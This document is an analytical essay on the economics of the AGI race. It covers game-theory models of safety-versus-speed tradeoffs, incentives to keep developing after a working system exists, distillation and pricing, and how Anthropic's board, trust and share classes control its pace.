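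In Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita's model (*Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, 2026), each company divides a limited amount of money, staff and computing between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, though luck also affects when each company finishes. The chance of catastrophe depends on how the company that finishes first balanced speed and safety. If there is a catastrophe, every company suffers a large loss; otherwise, the winner takes a prize. The paper looks for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all companies divide their resources the same way and none can do better by changing its own division.

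As the number of companies grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Past a critical number of companies, AGI has a negative expected value for them, yet they keep racing to build it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (quoted by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris, 2026).

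A simplified example, with invented numbers and no uncertainty about timing, shows how the critical number arises. The winner gets $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs every company $300 billion. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. The chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe is the square root of the fraction of its resources it spends on speed, so if it spends 4% on speed, its AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

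Now let one of n equal companies spend 1% more on speed. Its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/n percent: half a percent with one rival, three-quarters of a percent with three. Winning instead of a rival gains it only the prize, because it would suffer from a catastrophe either way. The cost of the extra speed is that its own AGI, if it comes first, is slightly more likely to end in catastrophe. Gain and cost balance when

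d / (1 − d) = 2(n − 1)P / [n(P + L)],

where d is the chance of catastrophe, P the prize and L the loss.

| Companies | Resources spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of finishing first | Expected value if a rival finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 20% | $20 billion | −$60 billion |
| 3 | 6.3% | 25% | $0 | −$75 billion |
| 4 | 7.4% | 27% | −$9 billion | −$82 billion |
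| 5 | 8.2% | 29% | −$14 billion | −$86 billion |

The critical number of companies here is three. With four, even the winner expects to lose $9 billion, but a company beaten by a rival expects to lose $73 billion more, so each tries to win. Before the race is decided, each company expects to lose about $64 billion if it races and $75 billion if it drops out while the other three continue. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none can bring that about by dropping out.

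*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion by treating the decision to build AGI as an investment whose timing a company can choose. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies invest as fast as possible in a project with a negative expected value.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. In a small market, according to UChicago Harris, the companies may use extra resources to make AGI safer. Past the critical number, extra resources make AGI less safe. A government that restricts computing power could therefore slow a race between two developers but make it more dangerous.

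### What if the race has no finish line?

These results depend heavily on there being one winner, and so far the market for AI models has looked different. Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026, so a developer that falls behind can apparently come back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI might be a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. In a perpetual race, companies would still hurry, especially if they were close together, but a month's delay would hurt them much less than losing a race with only one winner.

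A company can sometimes benefit from entering a market late, because it can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, a strong advantage for the first company leads to premature releases, but companies may also wait too long because each hopes that another will do the experimenting. Waiting for others to experiment makes sense for a new use of AI whose dangers will soon become obvious, but less sense if the first serious failure could ruin everyone.

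The example with four companies also assumes that every company loses the same amount in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If the company responsible lost more, it would have a reason to hope that somebody else finished first, and it would spend more on safety. The model also has a fixed pool of resources, whereas investors can put more money into AI when the prize looks larger. In Gan's model, every developer keeps its own computing power as others join, and the risk still rises, from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

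Perhaps the most doubtful assumption in these models of the race is that safety always slows a company down. Business customers pay for some safety work, so the models apply only to safety work that takes time and brings in no customers.

### How much does a company mind losing?

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), separates the number of competitors from how badly each wants to beat the others. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it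 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But if it wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/n among n teams, its AI is more likely to fail, and this costs it ε/n. The two are equal when

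s = μ / (e × n),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and four teams run a 75% risk. If the four teams have an enmity of one half, their risk is 50% again. Only the product of e and n matters, so halving the enmity does exactly as much good as halving the number of teams.

A company's enmity toward its rivals depends mostly on money. If losing the race would bankrupt a company, its owners may see little difference between a rival's success and a disaster. A company has less to lose by being careful if it would still have a good business after losing, or if it owns shares in the winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* extends the model to take account of such differences. For example, companies may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if finishing first matters little, or if a disaster would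 damage the wider economy they depend on.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two equally matched teams in the example learned each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

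Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on careful development. Gan's three developers have three of them. They gain a lot if they all cooperate (shared upside) and lose a lot if none of them do (shared downside), with an expected payoff of $159 billion if they all slow down and $48 billion if they all race. A developer also risks little by cooperating when the others don't (low exposure), since it would lose a bearable $10 billion. But it can gain $65 billion by cheating, so the fourth condition, low advantage, is missing. That also weakens the fifth, trust, because a developer that expects the others to cheat would rather race, and it has good reason to expect cheating when they have so much to gain from it.

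Being first with a new medicine is also valuable, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulators, courts and customers prevent the same thing from happening there by making drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Drug companies still race, but cutting safety below a certain level no longer helps them win.

### Fewer rivals, larger prizes

In most of these models, having fewer developers weakens the race, and a larger prize strengthens it. The money in AI has both effects, because it is concentrated in a few companies competing for an enormous prize.

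Removing a competitor and shrinking the prize can reduce the risk by about the same amount. In Gan's model, removing one of three developers lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, with three developers still racing, lowers it to 49%. In the simplified AGI example, two companies competing for $200 billion run a 29% risk, more than three companies competing for $100 billion. A merger might therefore not improve safety if it convinced investors that the winner would take the whole market.

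The number of developers is also a poor measure of how hard they are racing. Askell and colleagues note that a company far ahead of the next one has less reason to trade safety for speed, so two developers a week apart may race harder than five spread over years. Gan finds that if each new developer adds a fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five, because there are more places for something to go wrong.

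A race also weakens if arriving early brings no advantage. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan's developers would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, developers would be tempted to publish late or withhold their best ideas, and developers in other countries could read whatever they did publish.

### The case that developers already have reason for care

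If AI is as dangerous as its developers say, they are in danger too. Anthropic's owners would lose $1.4 trillion in a disaster that destroyed the company. Suppose they believe its next model has a 2% chance of causing one, and that six more weeks of work would halve that chance. The delay would be worth $14 billion to them and cost $2.7 billion, so self-interest alone would be enough reason to choose it. Executives have more at stake than their shares, since a catastrophe could also kill their families.

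Rivalry doesn't necessarily remove a company's reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the danger grows or stays the same as the gap widens. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium, but "pacing" is, meaning that the companies advance together no faster than safety knowledge does. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

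Suppose that two companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and that safety can keep up with half that speed. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so pacing together is worth more to both companies than racing together if the risk of disaster is above 5% a year. This threshold is higher for products whose sales are growing as fast as those of today's AI models, so developers might need to fear a very large risk before they slowed down. But Fudenberg and Koh count only harm to the two companies. If the companies cared even a little about other people, pacing would be easier.

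Fudenberg and Koh's companies hold back because they see each other's progress and react. A company that speeds up knows its rival will follow, which leaves it with little extra profit and a much larger chance of disaster. Gan's developers race because each chooses one level of research for the whole takeoff, so rivals can't respond if one cheats. Real developers can change their plans, but they can't see everything their rivals are doing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams were safer when they knew less because each made only one decision and couldn't respond to the others.

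*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that danger comes only from building something more advanced than anyone has built before. When the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. The decision rule explains why. While the rival continues, stopping removes hardly any danger, so D is close to zero. Once the rival has stopped, the company that continues creates all the new danger, so D is as large as it can be.

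Two chief executives have described their own position similarly. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed. Neither remark committed a company to pausing, but a chief executive who expected his company only to gain from speed would have had little reason to say it.

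*Against racing to AGI (2025)* goes further and disputes that racing is in a racer's own interest, even before anyone has agreed to slow down. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that races creates some of the competition it says it is responding to.

### Why that may not be enough

Developers bear much of the risk of a total catastrophe but little of the damage from many smaller harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. Suppose a model makes online fraud easier and costs a hundred million people $200 each. That is $20 billion of damage, more than seven times the cost of a six-week delay. But hardly any victim would know which model the fraudster used,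 and no one would sue over $200, so the developer would lose nothing except perhaps some of its reputation.

Limited liability weakens a developer's incentive to slow down, even when the possible disaster is large. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage costs the owners of a $1.4 trillion company $1.4 trillion. The owners of a $20 billion company would lose only $20 billion, so a delay that costs them $2.7 billion makes sense only if it lowers the chance of ruin by at least 13.5 percentage points. A developer close to bankruptcy has almost nothing left to lose, so it may reasonably gamble on a dangerous model that could save it, because other people would bear most of the harm if the gamble failed.

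Even a very valuable developer can be in this position if its value depends on winning. Suppose a company will be worth $2 trillion if it wins the race and nothing if it loses. If it races, it has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 × $2 trillion = $900 billion. If it slows down, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, but its chance of winning falls to 20% and its expected value to $392 billion. The owners would therefore choose to race, even at five times the risk of catastrophe. This is Armstrong and colleagues' case of complete enmity, because the shareholders lose as much if a competitor wins as they do in a catastrophe.

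Courts could discourage racing by making developers pay for smaller disasters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability would deter unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is extinction, after which nobody could sue. Small and large disasters would come from the same failure to control the model, and a developer can't know in advance which will happen. If it has to pay for the small ones, it has a reason to fix the fault behind both. This would work less well if a model behaved safely until it could do enormous damage, because there would be no small disasters to learn from or pay for.

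The case for self-restraint also depends on developers believing in the danger, and informed people disagree widely about it. Gan cites an estimate of 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, a forecasting group's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI this century, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These figures describe different events, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they are far enough apart to change what a company should do. For this reason, the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma (2026)* lets readers enter their own probability of doom. The result ranges from ordinary competition at a tiny probability to a race that nobody should want to win at a high one.

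The most optimistic developer can then influence how fast the rest move. Suppose three developers honestly estimate that a delay would lower their chance of ruin by 1 point, 0.5 points and 0.1 points, and each would wait only for a reduction of at least 0.2 points. The first two would wait, but the third would go ahead. The other two could then prevent less of the danger by waiting and would stand to lose more customers, so they may decide to go ahead as well. The optimist might be right, but it is also the developer most likely to have underestimated the danger, and its owners would lose money by changing their minds.

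## Would development continue once a working system exists?

In most models of a race, the companies stop when one of them builds the system they all wanted. Real developers could carry on and build a better one. Whether they would depends on what the existing system can do, and people use "a working system" to mean very different things:

- a product that already sells, such as ChatGPT or Claude
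- a system that can do the work of most office employees
- a system that can design and train a more capable successor without human help

Development has continued at companies whose AI products already sell. OpenAI has had such a product since late 2022, and both it and its main competitors have trained more capable models ever since. Why they continue is less obvious, because a company with a good product often has a reason to leave it alone.

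### Why a monopolist might not improve its product

Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that a company's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit if it innovates and its profit if it doesn't. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow used this idea to show that a monopolist can have little to gain from innovating.

A monopolist gains less from a better product than a newcomer would, because the product replaces one the monopolist already sells. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from an AI model and no rival can enter the market. A better model would earn $14 billion a year, but its buyers would stop paying for the old one, so the monopolist would gain only $4 billion. A newcomer that took over the whole market with the better model would gain all $14 billion. If that model cost $6 billion a year to develop,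 only the newcomer would develop it.

Arrow's monopolist is safe from competitors. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist that fears a newcomer may have more reason to innovate than the newcomer does. Suppose the monopolist would earn $14 billion a year if it developed a better model first. If the newcomer did so instead, the newcomer would earn $7 billion a year and the monopolist would earn $3 billion from its old model. Their combined earnings would be only $10 billion because competition would force both to cut prices. The newcomer would pay up to $7 billion a year to be first, while the monopolist would pay up to $11 billion, the difference between $14 billion and $3 billion.

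In Gilbert and Newbery's argument, whoever is first gets a patent that shuts the other out. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result changes if the winner can sell the patent. If the newcomer could develop a better model for $2 billion a year and the monopolist for $5 billion, both could gain if the newcomer developed it and sold the monopolist the patent. The option to sell affects who develops the better model, but someone still develops it.

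Even a secure monopolist may want to improve its product. Arrow studied cheaper ways to make the same product, but *Product Innovation Incentives* considers new products and finds that a monopolist can gain more from a better one than a newcomer would. The monopolist can keep selling the old product and set both prices, while a newcomer has to compete with the old product. If the monopolist in the example could earn $18 billion by selling the better model to demanding customers and the old one to everyone else, it would gain $8 billion, more than the newcomer's $7 billion.

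Neither classic argument quite fits AI in 2026, because no developer is secure or able to shut out its rivals. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in about a year, and OpenAI can release a better model a month after Anthropic does. *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi, 2007) is the closest match. It points out that if rivals will make a company's product obsolete anyway, the company's own research doesn't change how soon that happens. The company would lose its old sales whatever it did, so the replacement effect disappears.

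For example, two developers with equally good models might earn $5 billion a year each. If only one releases a better model, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $1 billion. If both do, they still earn $5 billion each. Releasing a better model therefore adds $3 billion to a developer's earnings if its rival doesn't release one, and $4 billion if its rival does. If development costs $2 billion, both will pay for it, and both will end up $2 billion worse off than if neither had. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist is also motivated by fear of losing sales, but it keeps its monopoly.

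Anthropic's customers move on from old models quickly. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). Older models therefore brought in less than $3.4 billion. If the six months are counted back from the end of September, those older models are the ones released by the end of March, which earned all of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion. Their sales would then have fallen by more than a quarter between the two quarters, while Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled.

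Anthropic would have kept some of this revenue if it had halted development. Many customers switched from an old Claude model to a new one. Without the new model, some of them would have kept using the old one and others would have gone to OpenAI.

### How long can a finished model earn high profits?

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* looked at models that did as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The cheapest such model cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a 19-fold fall each year. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

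These figures probably exaggerate how fast a developer's income from an old model would shrink. A cheap model with the same test score may be worse at real work, and developers find cheaper ways to run their existing models. But in October 2026, Kedrosky still described token prices as "tumbling" and predicted that developers would find it harder to charge a premium for their newest models.

Suppose prices fall tenfold over a year and a model earns $10 billion in its first quarter. If usage stays the same, it earns $5.6 billion in the second quarter, $3.2 billion in the third and $1.8 billion in the fourth. Usage would have to grow by 78% a quarter to keep revenue level. It could grow that fast for a while. Use of Amazon's Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold in a year, which would more than make up for a tenfold fall in price. But Amazon kept adding better models to Bedrock during that year, which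 a developer that had halted could not do.

Open-weight models push prices down further. Any cloud company can sell access to one, so competition tends to push its price toward the cost of the computing needed to run it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were about a year behind the frontier, and in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. In January 2026 it put the average lag of Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, at seven months. The estimates use different methods, so they don't show a clear trend, but by any of them a leading developer has about a year or less before anyone can download a similar model.

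Rivals can catch up faster through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100.

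Distillation copies a model only partly. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its knowledge. A developer that already has a strong model can gain more from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer can block suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, but both can annoy honest customers.

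The table shows how faster copying could reduce the earnings of a model that costs $3 billion to train. The model earns $1 billion a month until a cheap rival matches it, then $0.1 billion a month for the rest of its first year.

| Months until a cheap rival matches it | First-year profit after training costs |
|---|---|
| 6 | $3.6 billion |
| 3 | $0.9 billion |
| 2 | $0 |
| 1 | −$0.9 billion |

Copying can therefore speed up development or stop it. A developer whose model has been matched after three months needs a new one to restore its profits. But if rivals matched every model within a month, no model would earn back its training cost, and investors would have good reason to stop funding new ones. Anthropic made an adjusted profit in the third quarter while also paying for its next models, which suggests that the industry has not reached that point.

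### Would developers rather serve customers than train?

Training and inference compete for the same computers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the research money went to experiments, and only a small part to the final training of the models OpenAI released.

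Anthropic has divided its computing in a similar way. It used $2.4 billion of computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026. If research and development used three to five times as much, serving customers took between a sixth and a quarter of the total.

Serving customers was much more profitable in the short run than research. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. Moving another $0.5 billion of computing from research to customers would have brought in an extra $3.4 billion at the same prices. Anthropic might have had to cut prices to find that many buyers, but even at half the price, the extra revenue would have been more than three times the cost of the computing.

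Anthropic could charge those prices only because its models were new. If prices fell tenfold over a year, the $6.80 would shrink to about $3.80 after three months and $0.68 after twelve, unless Anthropic found ways to serve more customers with the same computers. A developer with customers waiting has good reason to delay some research for a few months, but much less reason to give it up, because customers would pay less and less for its existing models. Cloud companies could more easily rely on inference for their income, because they earn money from usage whichever model is ahead.

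Inference can also be part of development. When Claude writes Anthropic's code or runs its experiments, Anthropic is using a finished model to build the next one. Some of the demand for inference comes from developers' own researchers, so growth in that demand is weak evidence that developers are losing interest in better models.

### What if a system could do most office work?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could replace most office workers would come close to meeting this definition, although it could not do physical work such as nursing or construction.

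For routine tasks, customers would eventually have little use for a better system. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a day and each mistake costs $50 to fix. A system that gets 99% of them right makes ten mistakes, which cost $500. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% saves $450 a day. Raising it again to 99.99% saves another $45, and a perfect system would save only $5 more. The company would then care more about price than accuracy, and developers would have more reason to make the system cheaper than to make it more capable.

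Other kinds of work have no such ceiling. A company being sued wants better arguments than its opponent's, and a bank wants to stop criminals whose tools keep improving. If one side buys a better model, the other needs one too. Scientific research also has plenty of room for improvement. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's filing that predicts much faster progress in biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer and Alzheimer's disease. A developer that has told investors this would probably not consider its work finished once it could automate an office.

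Once a working system exists, the replacement effect might finally matter. If only one developer had such a system and nobody could copy it, the developer could collect an enormous income for years and would gain little by replacing it. But open-weight models have so far trailed the best models by about a year or less. Once several companies could automate office work, prices would fall and each company would again need something better to sell. Development would probably slow for routine work and continue for everything else. Because developers train general models, improvements made for scientists and lawyers would reach everyone anyway.

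### Could a leader afford to stop?

A developer far ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead to make its models safer. If it is six months ahead and stops for three, it is still three months ahead when it resumes, and in the meantime customers have no better model to switch to. The pause does shorten the period in which the developer can charge high prices.

The developer would need to know how far ahead it is, though, and rivals keep their best models secret. Selling the model also shortens the lead, because rivals can distill it. The developer could keep the model for its own use, but then it would earn nothing from outside customers, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether the model was safe.

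Anthropic has not promised to use a lead in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same conditions. A six-month lead does not meet that standard. Anthropic later decided to delay pretraining on its own, which shows that it will accept a short delay under less demanding conditions.

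In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise would help the leader slow down. A developer with a competitor six weeks behind can't spend three months on safety without losing its lead. If the competitor stops and offers its staff and computers instead, the leader has time to be careful. The promise would do nothing, however, if OpenAI was ahead. It also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious, even though OpenAI would lose a lot of money if it decided that the rival was.

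The charter doesn't say what OpenAI's investors would get in return. Suppose OpenAI had a 20% chance of winning a business worth $5 trillion. If it withdrew, its investors would give up an expected $1 trillion, so they would want about a fifth of the winner as compensation. Such an agreement is possible, but the winner's owners would have to believe that OpenAI's help or withdrawal was worth $1 trillion to them.

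By 2026, rivals were making forecasts that came close to the trigger OpenAI had described in 2018. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw a chance of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That is more than two and a half years away, rather than the trigger's two, and a model that can train its successor might still fall short of AGI as OpenAI defines it.

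OpenAI had dropped the promise by then. The new principles it published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. If he is right, helping one project finish first would be a mistake, however careful that project is. But sharing the technology among several strong developers also keeps them competing.

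In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as a reason its incentives were sound, alongside a cap on investors' returns that was meant to keep OpenAI from chasing unlimited profit at the risk of releasing something catastrophic. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Money may not be the only reason OpenAI dropped both safeguards, since Altman's worry about concentrated power may be sincere. But keeping the promise would have cost little when OpenAI made it, because AGI seemed distant, and could have cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars by the time OpenAI gave it up.

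### Does Anthropic's business depend on self-improvement?

Once an AI system could build its own successor, a developer would need little human research to continue development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "closing the loop" and says that the company has not reached this point yet and that reaching it is not inevitable.

A developer with a system that automates AI research could still stop it, because each new model would need computers that the developer controls. But the next model would cost less in salaries and probably arrive sooner, so the developer would have a stronger financial reason to build it. The system would also be valuable even if no customer bought it, because it could improve the products that customers do buy. Booth (2026) reports in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both racing to automate AI research.

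Mowshowitz goes further and reads Anthropic's registration statement as a business plan that fails unless the company achieves recursive self-improvement. The blogger P. M. Carpenter reads the filing in much the same way. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) describes rapid self-improvement as something Anthropic considers essential because of its competitors and China.

Anthropic's critics make a similar point. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while telling investors that it is a "competitive advantage". The institute campaigns against this kind of research, so it has reason to choose the most damaging quotations. But it also cites a leaked 2023 presentation that offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching",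 so Anthropic was using the idea to attract investors long before it had much revenue.

The filing supports part of this reading. Nolan reported that Anthropic already relies on its models for much of its code and research, including safety research. In the amended version of November 2, Anthropic adds that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. InternetUA (2026) reported that this warning concerns future models, not those already on sale.

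These passages show that Anthropic depends on AI to speed up its research, but not that it would fail unless an AI system took over the research completely. Still, a developer can fall badly behind long before anyone fully automates its research. According to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit evaluator METR found evidence that Anthropic's use of AI had made development nearly twice as fast. If one of two equal developers worked at double speed for a year, it would finish a year's work ahead of the other. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so a developer that far behind could lose much of its business.

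Mowshowitz is therefore right about the direction of Anthropic's plans, but the strongest version of his reading, that the company could not survive without recursive self-improvement, is hard to reconcile with what Amodei says in public. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A chief executive who thought his company's survival depended on it would have little reason to add "if at all", unless every rival had to hold back as well. A more cautious reading is that Anthropic has to use AI in its research almost as much as its rivals do. That still gives Anthropic and each of its rivals a strong reason to continue.

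Anthropic might also find it hard to stop at the right moment. In the filing, as quoted by Carpenter, the company warns that a flaw in one model could spread to the models it helps build, "compounding across successive versions", and that the company may not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. InternetUA reported that Anthropic acknowledges in the amended version that this has already happened. A developer that sincerely intended to stop before its models improved too quickly could learn months later that it had passed that point.

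## Do investors and boards control the pace?

A chief executive who wants to delay a model answers to a board of directors, which shareholders elect in most companies. Delaware, the legal home of Anthropic and most large American companies, does not require directors to make as much money as possible for shareholders as soon as possible, although many people believe the law requires this.

### What do directors owe shareholders?

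Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. If they do both, judges applying the business judgment rule almost never second-guess the decision, even if it loses money.

The law also lets directors consider the long run. In 1989 the media company Time turned down a takeover bid far above its share price because its directors preferred their own plan to merge with Warner. Delaware's Supreme Court sided with the directors, holding that it was their job to choose the time frame for the company's goals. By the same reasoning, an ordinary company's board could delay a model for six weeks to avoid lawsuits or keep customers' trust.

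The law limits a board's freedom to put other goals ahead of shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a defense that the founders of Craigslist had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly because they openly said they were not trying to increase the company's value for its shareholders. A board that delayed a model purely to protect strangers, at a permanent cost to shareholders, would have a similarly weak legal position. But few boards would have to give that reason, since they could defend almost any safety measure as good for the company's reputation.

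Neglecting safety can also breach directors' duties. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the company's directors because the board appeared to have no system for overseeing food safety.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. Anthropic tells investors that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Its outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the board can pursue all three at once. If a model would help criminals defraud pensioners at no cost to Anthropic, the board could hold it back and say openly that it was doing so for the pensioners' sake.

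But pensioners could not use this law to make the board hold the model back. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Public benefit status therefore does little to make an unwilling board slow down, although it protects directors who want to.

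### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic added a second safeguard, a trust of up to five people who have no financial interest in the company and who elect most of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the challenges of transformative AI. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also gave its founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the resulting five classes of shares in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

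| Who holds the shares | Class | What the holders can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Elect and remove four of the seven directors, with a check on one of them | Vote on general shareholder matters |
| Seven co-founders, through a company they own | F (one share) | Cast 50.1% of general votes and so elect the other three directors | Choose the trust's four directors |
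| Other employees | E | Vote on a few special matters | Vote on anything else |
| The public, founders and others | A | Share the remaining 49.9% of general votes | Outvote the founders' share |
| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | N | Receive the same profits per share as Class A | Vote, except where the law requires it |

If the founders wanted to delay a model and public investors wanted Anthropic to hurry, the investors could complain or sell their shares, but they couldn't replace the board. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how to cast the Class F vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, so the public gains influence only when the founders are divided. The founders keep 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic sells more shares, until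 fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

If the trust wanted a delay and the founders didn't, it would have to work through the board, by electing directors who would then order the delay or dismiss the chief executive. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the trust can stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy under the registration statement.

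Even that might fail, because the trust doesn't fully control its fourth seat. TechCrunch reported that when the trust fills this seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and let Anthropic's employees vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders would each be sure of three seats, and the employees might decide who fills the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

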